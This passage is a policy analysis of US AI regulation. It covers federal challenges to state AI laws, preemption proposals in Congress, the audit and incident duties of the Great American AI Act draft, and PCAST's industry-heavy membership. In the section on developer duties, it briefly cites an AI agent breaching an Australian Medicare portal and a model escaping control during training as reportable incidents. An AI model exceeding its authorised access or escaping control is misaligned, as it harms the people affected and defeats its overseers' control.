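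In both states, the department joined a legal challenge that xAI had started, and neither law concerns the safety of frontier models. In November the department created another AI task force, but that one coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### What a ruling would settle

A win in the Colorado trial court would bind only the parties. xAI asked the judge to stop Weiser from enforcing the law "against xAI," so Google or OpenAI might have to bring their own suits if he tried to enforce it against them. Judges elsewhere could follow the opinion but wouldn't have to.

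An appeals court ruling would bind federal courts in Colorado and five nearby states. California, New York and Illinois, the states with the main frontier-model laws, are in three other circuits. Only the Supreme Court could settle the matter for all of them, and the result would depend on the legal ground it chose.

| Ground | If the challengers won | If they lost |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Clause | States might have to limit their laws to decisions made within their borders | Companies that want uniform rules would have to get them from Congress |
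| Compelled speech | Disclosure rules on safety, training data and chatbots would all be open to attack | Disclosure would become the safest kind of state AI law |
| Equal protection | Many laws against unintended discrimination would be in doubt; frontier-model laws would be unaffected | States could return to Colorado's 2024 approach |

The legal argument the administration chose in Colorado is therefore the least useful one against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. xAI's appeal over training data could weaken those laws more, even though it does not involve discrimination.

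### Changing a law without a ruling

Colorado replaced its law 35 days after xAI sued. When the company filed, legislators had not introduced a bill to amend the law that year, and their session had about a month left. They had twice failed to fix it in 2025. So the suit may have helped. But the law's June 30 start date was approaching, and Polis and Weiser had wanted changes for almost two years, so they might well have got a new law without the suit.

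A lawsuit can add pressure on a state to repeal its law, because defending the law costs money and a state that loses a constitutional case usually has to pay the other side's lawyers as well. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), Virginia drivers had won a preliminary injunction against a law that suspended their licenses over unpaid court fines, but the legislature repealed the law before the case ended. The Supreme Court held that the state did not owe the drivers' legal fees. The decision gives a legislature that expects to lose more reason to repeal a law before the case ends, since doing so can save the state money.

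A suit also gives more leverage to officials who already want to change a law. Colorado's attorney general agreed to the pause within about two weeks. Minnesota's attorney general opposed xAI's requests and asked the judge to dismiss the case. The Minnesota law, which legislators had passed almost unanimously, stayed in force.

Colorado quickly replaced its 2024 law, and courts generally dismiss claims against a law that no longer exists. The Justice Department may therefore never get a ruling on the 2024 law that it could use against another state.

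## Proposals in Congress for one national rule

Congress can displace state AI laws with a statute, which neither Trump's December 2025 order nor the Justice Department's lawsuits can do on their own. Its members have tried repeatedly since May 2025, but none of their proposals had become law by early December 2026. The proposals have become narrower, and the later ones would set federal rules in place of the state laws they displace.

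### From a ten-year pause to a three-year bar

The House passed the broadest proposal in May 2025 as part of Trump's budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, without creating federal rules to replace them. Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. But Senate rules keep out provisions that don't affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband grants.

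Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wanted to protect Tennessee's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She negotiated a five-year version of the provision with Cruz, but abandoned it a day later and led the effort to strike the provision entirely. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it on July 1.

That November, Republicans were again "shopping language" to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They hoped to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress passes almost every year. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise dropped the plan in early December after members of both parties objected, and Trump signed his order against state laws within days.

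The White House framework of March 2026 was a four-page list of recommendations, not a bill. In it, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers for what other people do with their models. The White House proposed protections for children and creators but opposed creating a new federal regulator for AI. Companies would have gained broad protection from state AI laws while taking on few new duties for frontier models.

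Blackburn published a much longer draft the same month and named it after the president. It would have displaced state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, but it also included a duty of care for AI developers, rules on children's online safety, and the repeal of Section 230. In exchange for preemption, technology companies would have lost a liability shield they have defended for decades.

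On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes them as writing that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties." The draft would bar state laws about model development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this with the much broader moratorium the Senate had rejected.

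House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI." The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action but noted opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

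Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill scales its requirements to the size of the developer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that it would set national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Americans for Responsible Innovation responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The bill was still in committee on September 9, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

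| Proposal | State laws affected | Federal rules offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May–July 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None | Senate struck it out, 99–1 |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Enforcement of state AI laws | No agreed text | Left out |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development, and others it considers burdensome | Mainly on children and creators | Recommendations only |
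| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, among others | Duty of care, children's safety, repeal of Section 230 | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | Led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Aims to prevent a patchwork of state rules | Similar subjects, scaled to developer size | In committee on September 9 |

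### What section 121 would displace

Under the one-sentence preemption clause in section 121 of the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, no state or local government could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The preemption clause in the federal law on medical devices uses similar wording, and the Supreme Court enforced it in *Riegel*.

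Development means what a developer does to a model before deployment. It includes setting training goals, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets the safety or capability thresholds for release. Deployment means making the model available to use, copy or combine with other software.

The draft then protects three kinds of state law:

- laws of general applicability and the common law, so people could still sue a developer for negligence
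- laws on activities that happen "upon or after" deployment, including how companies offer and use AI products
- laws that help state officials use the powers the draft itself gives them

These definitions make it possible to sort particular state laws, although some laws have parts on both sides of the line.

| State law | Probable result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on frontier models | Core displaced, the rest unclear | Its safety frameworks cover risk assessment before release; some of its other duties apply later |
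| Colorado's SB 26-189, on automated decisions | Mostly kept | Its notices and explanations concern the use of a system |
| An election-deepfake law, such as Texas's from 2019 | Kept | It punishes people for publishing a deceptive video close to an election |
| A chatbot law for minors | Mostly kept | Warnings and self-harm rules apply while the chatbot is running |

California's law, SB 53, is the hardest case. A company would argue that the law makes it explain how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and that the draft's definition of development includes this decision. California could answer that the law regulates what companies publish and leaves them free to train and test as they like. The company probably has the better argument about the framework it must publish, because the state also penalizes a developer for failing to follow it.

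Some of the other duties in SB 53 could survive, but courts would have to consider each one separately. A report that a released model has injured people concerns an event after deployment, while a report that a model escaped control during training concerns an earlier one. The summary that accompanies a new model is harder to classify because the company publishes it at release but describes work it did earlier.

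The part of Colorado's law most vulnerable to preemption is the requirement that developers give documentation to businesses using their systems. Some of that documentation may describe training, but the duty arises when a developer supplies a product, so it would probably survive. A chatbot law would be at greater risk if it required a company to train its model in a certain way or test it on simulated conversations with children before launch. A legislature could avoid most of that risk by regulating what the chatbot may do once children are using it.

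The draft also leaves unclear whether states could regulate a company's internal use of a model. For the federal duties, it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Section 121 has its own definition for preemption, which doesn't mention third parties. A company that gives a new model to its own engineers might therefore have "deployed" it under Section 121, and a state could regulate that use. If a court decided otherwise, states couldn't regulate anything a company does with a model before outsiders get it, however long that takes.

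Section 121's bar on state rules is also wider than the federal duties, because it covers "any" AI model while the duties cover only frontier models. It would block a state rule on how a small company trains a model to screen tenants, and no federal rule would take its place. The drafters could close this gap by limiting section 121 to frontier models.

### What developers would owe in return

The draft takes many of its federal duties from California law. It uses SB 53's thresholds for computing power, revenue and catastrophic risk, its reporting deadline and its $1 million penalty, but goes further than California in several ways.

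Under the draft, large developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It would have to cover risks from models they use only internally. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control, a failure of a model's safeguards and theft of its weights, even if nobody gets hurt. The OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal could well count as a loss of control.

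Large developers would also need an audit every six months from an organization licensed by CAISI. Auditors would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems. They would have to be independent of the AI industry, a requirement that September's White House accord leaves undefined. Their reports would go to CAISI and to any state attorney general who opts in. The reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and CAISI would publish only summaries across companies. Illinois, by contrast, will make each company publish a redacted copy of its audit.

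An auditor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $100 billion a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is:

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion a year

The model would pass easily, despite roughly a one in ten chance of a trillion-dollar disaster within a decade. Comparing costs and benefits this way is defensible for society as a whole, but the company and its customers get most of the benefits, while people who never used the model share the risk. The result also depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure well.

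A failed audit would carry no automatic penalty. The developer would have to answer its auditor's recommendations and describe the steps it has taken, "if any." Penalties would apply to a company that skips the audit, refuses its auditor access or misleads officials, and could reach $1 million for each day of a violation. The Commerce Department could make the system stricter by writing regulations on risk thresholds, but developers would not need official approval before releasing a model.

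State attorneys general who opt in could enforce the federal duties in court, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold. States would lose much of their power to write the rules but keep some power to enforce them. However, one clause bars any government from using information that a company gives CAISI for the center's listed duties to regulate that company, and those duties include running the audit system. A company could cite that clause against an enforcement case built on its own audit, even though other sections are plainly written with such cases in mind.

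The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, with double back pay for those who lose their jobs. It would also put CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for it through 2029, ten times its current budget. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The timing favors developers at first. If the draft had become law on January 1, 2027, the bar on state laws would have started that day, but the framework and the first audit would not have been due until January 1, 2028. Three more audits would have followed before the audit rules, most of the other duties and the bar all expired at the start of 2030. The displaced state laws would probably become enforceable again then, because preemption suspends a state law without repealing it. Both sides would lose something when the provisions expired, so they would have a reason to negotiate a renewal.

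### The case for a single rule

Supporters of a single rule argue that state rules conflict, that complying with all of them is costly, that the cost slows AI development, and that the delay helps China.

The three state frontier laws that AEI compared don't strictly conflict. They cover similar ground, and a company that reports incidents fast enough for New York and Illinois also meets California's deadline. Companies have more reason to complain about laws on hiring, insurance and chatbots, which vary more in their definitions and requirements. Even there, most differences add work but don't make it impossible to obey two states at once.

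There is less evidence on cost than the confident claims in the debate suggest. The most quoted estimate is that a ten-year pause on state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion. It comes from the research arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose funders include Amazon, Google and Meta. Most of that sum is tax revenue the government would collect if lighter regulation sped up AI adoption and economic growth. A smaller part comes from cheaper federal purchases.

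Some arithmetic shows how much growth the estimate needs. Federal revenue is about 17% of the economy's output. If the whole sum came from taxes, the pause would have to produce this much additional output:

$600 billion ÷ 0.17 ≈ $3.5 trillion over ten years

That is about $350 billion a year, or a little more than 1% of the US economy. AI might well add that much, but the estimate attributes the gain to the absence of state laws. Few of those laws were in force when the association published the estimate in 2025, so nobody could have measured their effect on growth. The estimate also leaves out the value of any harm the laws would prevent. And it concerns a broad ten-year pause, so it is a poor guide to a three-year bar on development rules with new federal duties.

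The history of privacy law is a reason for caution about such forecasts. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose donors include technology companies, estimated that 50 different state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. About 20 states have passed comprehensive privacy laws since 2018, and many copied one another. Companies spend more on lawyers as a result, but they don't face 50 unrelated sets of rules.

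The June draft would also raise costs for the largest developers, because it requires two outside audits a year, more than any of the three states requires. Uniformity may be worth the expense to a company that fears stricter state laws later, but the draft offers more protection from future rules than relief from current ones.

Little evidence suggests that state laws have slowed frontier AI. SB 53 imposes no waiting period, since a developer can publish its report on the day it releases a model. States passed well over 200 AI laws between January 2025 and July 2026, and companies released six frontier models in one three-month stretch of that period. Development might have been even faster without the laws, but federal officials caused the best-documented delays of 2026, to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

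The claim about China depends on the preceding claims. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports the industry, said state regulation is "going to slow us in the race against China" in an interview in BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. China also regulates its developers. Since 2023 it has required companies to register many public chatbots with the government and put them through a security assessment before launch. California instead requires a published document. A state ban on certain kinds of training could give Chinese companies a real advantage, but no state with a frontier law has passed such a ban.

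The case for a single rule is stronger when based on future state laws. Fifty legislatures could pass stricter and less compatible laws, and a developer can't easily train a different model for each state. National security also gives the federal government a stronger claim to regulate AI development than to regulate how a landlord screens tenants. Both points support a uniform federal rule with real duties, but not a moratorium that only blocks state laws.

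### The case for state rules

Defenders of state laws point out that Congress has passed no general AI law. It has acted on narrower problems. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. But Congress has left frontier safety, hiring systems and companion chatbots almost entirely to the states. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* compares the situation to online privacy, where years of disagreement over preemption have helped prevent a federal law.

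Congress has not acted, but the record of the past two years suggests that state regulation has increased the pressure on it to do so, rather than making action less urgent. Companies that faced no federal duties became interested in a national standard once states began to regulate them. Lawmakers who wanted federal duties could then offer preemption in return. The June draft is a product of that bargain. A moratorium on state regulation would have given companies what they wanted at the start, leaving Congress with less to offer them.

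States can also learn by trying out rules, and Congress can copy what works. New York's revised law and the thresholds in the June draft are good evidence of copying. But lawmakers have learned much less from results, because the state laws are either very new or not yet in force. Nobody yet knows whether published frameworks prevent accidents. Copying also limits what lawmakers can learn, because they can compare fewer approaches when three laws are nearly identical.

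A bar in 2027 would interrupt these experiments when they are about to produce useful evidence. Illinois companies, for example, are due to publish their first redacted audits in 2028. If Congress waited until 2029, it would know what those audits found and what they cost.

The claim that harms are local is true of only some uses of AI. When a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm or a faulty system rejects a tenant, the harm falls on someone in one state, and states have long handled consumer protection, housing and family matters. A cyberattack or a biological weapon could harm people in many states at once.

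This is a good argument for dividing the work roughly as section 121 does, with the federal government regulating development and the states regulating use. It is a weaker argument for overriding state development rules before federal rules take effect. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, so until Congress acts, California's law is the closest thing the country has to a national rule.

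A federal floor would avoid that gap. The Center for American Progress points to the Clean Air Act, which sets a national baseline and lets states go further. The analogy is useful but imperfect, because under that act most states can't write their own emission standards for new cars. California can ask for a federal waiver, and other states may then adopt its standards, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. Congress could similarly let one state exceed the federal standard for frontier models and let the others choose between the two.

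### Divisions in both parties and the new Congress

Whittaker calls preemption the Republicans' "biggest internal divide on tech" in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, a blog post for the center-left think tank Third Way. Cruz, Scalise and the White House want national uniformity. Republican governors such as Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders have defended their states' power to regulate, and many members of Congress from Republican states are reluctant to override laws their own parties passed at home. Blackburn ended the 2025 moratorium and then wrote her own preemption bill. She seems to have objected to preemption without federal protections.

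Democrats disagree about what they should accept in return for preemption. Trahan, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia joined three Republicans in backing the June draft. Preemption had already brought "significant pushback for Trahan," Mollenkamp wrote when the draft came out. Her critics can point out that the draft would bar state laws immediately but start the audits later. California Attorney General Rob Bonta prefers a federal minimum that states could exceed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

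These divisions matter more because ending Senate debate on a bill usually takes 60 votes, unless it is a budget bill. Before the elections, the Institute for Law & AI wrote in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators and that the most likely outcome was no deal.

In November, Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January. Smith (2026) predicts in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Democrats will control the committees and decide which bills get a vote, so a moratorium with nothing in return has little chance. To pass a bill, they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Trahan's side can therefore ask for stronger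 duties than it got in June, but it will probably have to offer some preemption to get them.

If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The annual defense bill is usually one of the last large bills of a session that could carry a preemption clause, but by early December Congress had not enacted preemption through this year's defense bill or any other. The New York, Illinois and Colorado laws are due to take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins. By then, companies will have paid much of the cost of complying with them, which makes it harder to argue that preemption would save that money.

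## Advisory committees and the President's science council

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 regulates advisory groups that include people from outside government, such as the president's science council, PCAST. It does not cover most of the other ways technology executives reach the White House, so an executive's advice on AI can fall under very different rules depending on how it is given.

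### What the act requires

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, an advisory committee is a group that the president, an agency or a statute sets up to advise the president or an agency. The act also covers groups that officials "utilize" for advice but did not create. It applies whether the group is called a council, a panel or a task force, but it exempts groups whose members are all federal employees. Congress wrote the act partly because industry groups were getting private access to officials, and partly because many committees kept meeting long after they were needed.

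A committee under the act has to:

- file a charter, which states its purpose and whom it advises, before it meets
- have members who are "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work to be done
- announce its meetings in the Federal Register, normally at least 15 days ahead
- meet in public and accept written statements from anyone
- keep detailed minutes and open its records to the public, including working papers and drafts

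A federal official must approve and attend each advisory committee meeting. Most committees expire after two years unless the government renews them. Officials can close a session to protect classified material or trade secrets, among other reasons. Subcommittees can keep more of the work from the public, because the government's rules let them meet in private if they report only to their parent committee. A council can therefore do the detailed work in a subcommittee and then approve a nearly finished report in public.

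FACA does not give outsiders a right to sue, so they usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act.

### Five ways to get advice

| Source of advice | Example | Does FACA apply? | Who can end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential committee | PCAST | Yes | The president |
| Committee created by statute | National AI Advisory Committee | Yes | Congress |
| Board created by an agency | Homeland Security's AI board | Usually, but this department can exempt its boards | The agency |
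| Task force of officials | Super Intelligence Force | No | The president |
| Private call | David Sacks's call to Trump on May 21, 2026 | No | Either person |

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) to advise the president on federal AI research and related policy. It passed the act creating the committee over Trump's veto on January 1, 2021, as part of the annual defense bill. NAIAC's draft report for the incoming Trump administration incorrectly stated that he had signed the act in December 2019. The draft covered ten subjects, from jobs to law enforcement, and recommended more money for the AI Safety Institute, a testing center now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Trump cannot abolish NAIAC by executive order, but no law requires him to follow its advice.

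An agency's own board has no such protection. In order 14110, Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to set up a board on AI and critical infrastructure. The secretary named 22 members in April 2024, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, along with civil rights leaders and public officials. The board had published one set of guidelines by January 2025, when the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. Other agencies followed. The government has dismissed hundreds of expert advisers since Trump took office, according to *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026).

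The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) does not cover the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's AI task force, as long as only government officials belong to it. Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael lead it, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The exemption depends only on members' current employers, so it is not affected by Kupor's past job as a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the firm and still works there, sits on the President's science council (PCAST), which FACA covers.

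### Where courts have drawn the line

In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that FACA did not cover an American Bar Association committee that had for decades rated possible federal judges in confidence for the Justice Department. Two advocacy groups wanted the committee's meetings and records opened, and the case depended on the meaning of "utilize" in the act. Justice William Brennan conceded that the department used the committee in the ordinary sense of the word, but wrote that on that reading FACA would apply even if a president visiting an American Legion post asked its leaders about military policy. The Court excluded the committee because a private organization had created, funded and run it. Three other justices thought the text did cover the committee, but that applying it would unconstitutionally interfere with the president's power to choose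 judges.

*AAPS v. Clinton* (1993) was about who counts as an official. President Clinton had put Hillary Clinton in charge of a health care task force whose other members were cabinet secretaries and White House officials. A doctors' association argued that the task force had to meet in public because she was a private citizen. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, treating the president's spouse as the equivalent of an official.

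The judges were less sure about a working group of several hundred people that did research for the task force, because it included outside consultants. They said that FACA covers a formal group of private citizens who give joint advice but not a loose collection of individuals who each give their own opinion, and that a group could fall between the two. They sent the case back to the trial court to determine where the working group fell in that range.

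The same court made the act easier to avoid in 2005, in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. Environmental and watchdog groups alleged that energy lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were effectively members. The court held that outsiders, however influential, count as members only if they have a vote or, in a group that decides by consensus, a veto.

A court can halt the work of a group that is plainly covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act but doesn't comply with it. In *NAACP Legal Defense Fund v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates ruled against a commission on policing that Attorney General William Barr had set up at Trump's request. Its members all came from law enforcement, it had filed no proper charter, and it had done much of its work in private. Bates ordered it to stop until it complied. He later let the Justice Department publish the commission's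 report, but only with a notice about the violations.

### Company heads at the table

These cases bear on the task force's dealings with AI companies. On December 3, 2026, its leaders met the six companies that had signed the White House accord in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the two sides "agreed" on dates for the accord's main promises, which had none before. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a schedule for technical controls. By January 31, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

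FACA probably does not apply to that meeting. The companies look different from the bar association's committee because the government convened them, but each company made promises about its own conduct rather than giving the president joint advice. Any company could refuse a date, but it would be vetoing its own promise, not a recommendation to Trump.

A standing group would be a harder case. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. If they made the six chief executives regular members and asked the group to recommend, by consensus, who counts as an independent auditor, each executive would have a veto over joint advice to the government. Under the 2005 test, the group would then need a charter, public meetings and a balanced membership. A group of six developers and their regulators would have trouble meeting the balance requirement.

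Officials could avoid all of this by asking each executive separately or by keeping the final vote to themselves. The law therefore gives them a reason to keep the companies' role informal, even if the companies end up with just as much influence. Clayton may have another option. As Director of National Intelligence, he can exempt a committee that his office sets up or uses if he decides that national security prevents it from complying with FACA.

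### PCAST before 2025

President Truman created a science advisory committee in 1951. Eisenhower moved it into the White House in 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nixon abolished it in 1973, after some members had publicly opposed projects he supported, including a supersonic airliner. George H. W. Bush revived the idea as PCAST in 1990, and every president since has had a version of it.

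Each new president normally replaces the order that created the last council and names new members. Trump did so with Executive Order 14177 on January 23, 2025. The order allows up to 24 members. The two chairs are the president's science adviser and the "A.I. and Crypto Czar," according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). Michael Kratsios and David Sacks held those positions. Members are unpaid and advise on science, technology, education and innovation.

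Trump took 14 months to name anyone else. Biden had needed about eight.

### The members

White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026), a release of March 25, named the first 13 members. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, lists their jobs:

- Technology companies that build AI or sell the computing it needs: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, and Michael Dell of Dell Technologies
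- Other business: Andreessen; Jacob DeWitte, who runs a nuclear power company; Bob Mumgaard, who runs a fusion company; David Friedberg, formerly of an agricultural technology company; and Fred Ehrsam, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase
- Universities: the physicist John Martinis of the University of California, Santa Barbara

Biden's council makes a useful comparison. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) for July 11 list 28 members, one of them Biden's science adviser. Leaving out the officials who co-chaired each council, and sorting people by their main job around the time of their appointment, gives these totals:

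| Background | Biden's council, July 2024 | Trump's council, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, chips and large-scale computing | 4 (15%) | 7 (54%) |
| Other business and investment | 3 (11%) | 5 (38%) |
| Universities | 17 (63%) | 1 (8%) |
| Nonprofits and former officials | 3 (11%) | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 13 |

A few of Biden's members fit two categories, but reclassifying two or three of them would hardly change the proportions. More appointments would follow "in the near future," according to the March release. If the co-chairs count toward the limit of 24, nine seats were open. Even if Trump gave all nine to university scientists, the council would have 10 of them among its 22 outside members, or 45%.

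Biden's industry members also held different positions in their companies. His member from Nvidia was its chief scientist, William Dally, whereas Trump appointed its chief executive. Taylor found the same pattern under earlier presidents, including Trump in his first term. Then, eight of the 15 people who served on PCAST were university scientists, and only two of the other seven were chief executives. A chief scientist can presumably say more about how a technology works than a chief executive, who can commit a company's money and speaks for its shareholders.

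Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* criticized the council for having "just one scientist." That is true if only members who work at a university count, but Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard all have doctorates from MIT in engineering or physics. The council is weaker in other fields, with no medical researcher, climate scientist or social scientist, and nobody whose main work is AI safety.

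*President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (American Educational Research Association, 2026) quotes the requirement in Trump's order that members have "diverse perspectives and expertise." FACA separately requires a fair balance for the work at hand. A council full of executives is easy to defend when the advice is about building more chip factories or power plants, but harder to defend for the report that the task force commissioned in October, which Gold says will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability." Zuckerberg, Huang, and Brin would be advising the government on how closely to watch their own businesses. Zuckerberg and Huang signed the accord on behalf of their companies, and Brin is a major shareholder in the parent company of Google, which also signed.

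A lawsuit over the council's lack of balance would probably fail. Bates was willing to enforce the balance requirement in 2020, but a federal appeals court in California had refused in 2008 because it found no workable standard in the act. Nobody can sue Trump under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger would have to sue an agency that supports the council. The government could also fix much of the imbalance by appointing a few safety researchers to the open seats.

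### Meetings and reports

The new council has left very little public record. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, asked the administration for more transparency about PCAST and noted that the administration's *2025 Science and Technology Highlights* never mentioned it. The omission is not surprising, since the council had no outside members in 2025. By early December 2026, it had had outside members for more than eight months but did not appear to have published minutes or a report.

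Under Biden, the public could at least watch the final stage of the council's work on a report. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) for April 23 record a livestreamed session at which members discussed a report on using AI in scientific research and considered it for approval. The same open-meeting rules apply to Trump's council, so it will need a legal reason for closing the session if it adopts its AI risk report without an announced meeting.

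### Conflicts of interest

Most outside advisers who give the government their own judgment are "special government employees." The status is for people who are expected to work no more than 130 days in any 365. There are about 260 weekdays in a year, so the limit amounts to half-time work:

130 ÷ 52 = 2.5 days a week

A criminal statute bars these employees, like ordinary ones, from working on a particular matter that affects their own financial interests. General advice about science funding is usually too broad to be a particular matter, but advice about a handful of frontier AI developers probably is one, because it concerns a small, identifiable group of companies.

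Ethics rules make an exception for members of advisory committees whose only conflict comes from an outside job, as long as the advice affects their employer in the same way as its competitors. A salaried chief scientist can often rely on this. The exception does not extend to shares, and the separate allowance for publicly traded shares stops at $25,000 in any one affected company. Suppose a member holds $10 billion in a chipmaker and the council recommends looser export rules that would lift the price by 1%:

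$10 billion × 0.01 = $100 million

That member would have to stay out of the discussion or get a waiver. The official who appoints an advisory committee member can grant a waiver after certifying that the government's need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. Other employees usually face a stricter test, under which the interest must be too small to be likely to affect their work. The test is looser for committee members on the theory that they only make recommendations and do so in public, but that reasoning is weaker if the committee meets in private.

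Sacks needed conflict-of-interest waivers before he had any work to do at PCAST. He became AI and crypto czar in January 2025 as a special government employee and remained a partner in his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. In March 2025 the White House counsel gave him a waiver for cryptocurrency policy. According to the waiver, he and the firm had sold more than $200 million in crypto-related investments, of which at least $85 million was his. He received another waiver for AI later that year. In November 2025 *The New York Times* counted 449 AI-related companies in which he still had a stake, directly or through the firm. Sacks denied that he had a conflict of interest.

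Selling the largest holdings reduces the temptation. But venture investors make most of their money from a few companies they cannot identify in advance, so the several hundred small stakes that remain may still be enough to matter.

The 130-day limit also became an issue in September 2025, when Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats asked how many days Sacks had worked. Working three days a week adds up to 156 days a year, which is over the limit. Going over does not by itself break the law, because the status depends on an estimate that the government makes in good faith at the start of an appointment. But it is then difficult for the government to give the same estimate for another year, and Sacks would have found it very hard to combine an ordinary government post with a partnership at Craft.

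### Whether Sacks kept his old job

Sacks gave up the post of AI and crypto czar in late March 2026, when Trump announced the new PCAST members. Some sources imply that he kept it. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* reported that he would keep both roles and quoted an unnamed senior adviser as saying that Sacks "will always be" the president's czar, which sounds more like a compliment than a job description. The article also dates PCAST's creation to that same week, 14 months too late. On April 9, Zeitzer (2026), in *White House Announces New Members of President's Council on Science and Technology*, still called Sacks the special adviser for AI and crypto, but the sentence describes who chairs the council under the January 2025 order.

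In late September Trump was close to naming a new AI czar, which is consistent with the post being vacant. A video on the page of CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) described Clayton as the likely choice. The time limit is a plausible reason for Sacks's move, because he had held a half-time appointment for 14 months and chairing a council takes far fewer days.

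The change considerably reduced Sacks's formal powers. As czar, he had a part in nearly every step of the December 2025 order against state AI laws, while a co-chair of PCAST can only recommend. He did not need a title, however, to make his phone call in May. The council's rules also give the second chair to the czar, a post Sacks no longer holds, though Trump can keep him in the chair by amending the order.

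## When advice shapes policy and when it only lends authority

PCAST can recommend any policy but cannot order one, so its reports matter only if someone with power uses them. Advice has drafting influence when it changes the text of an order, a rule or a budget. It provides legitimation when its expert authority makes a decision easier to accept, whether or not the experts changed anything.

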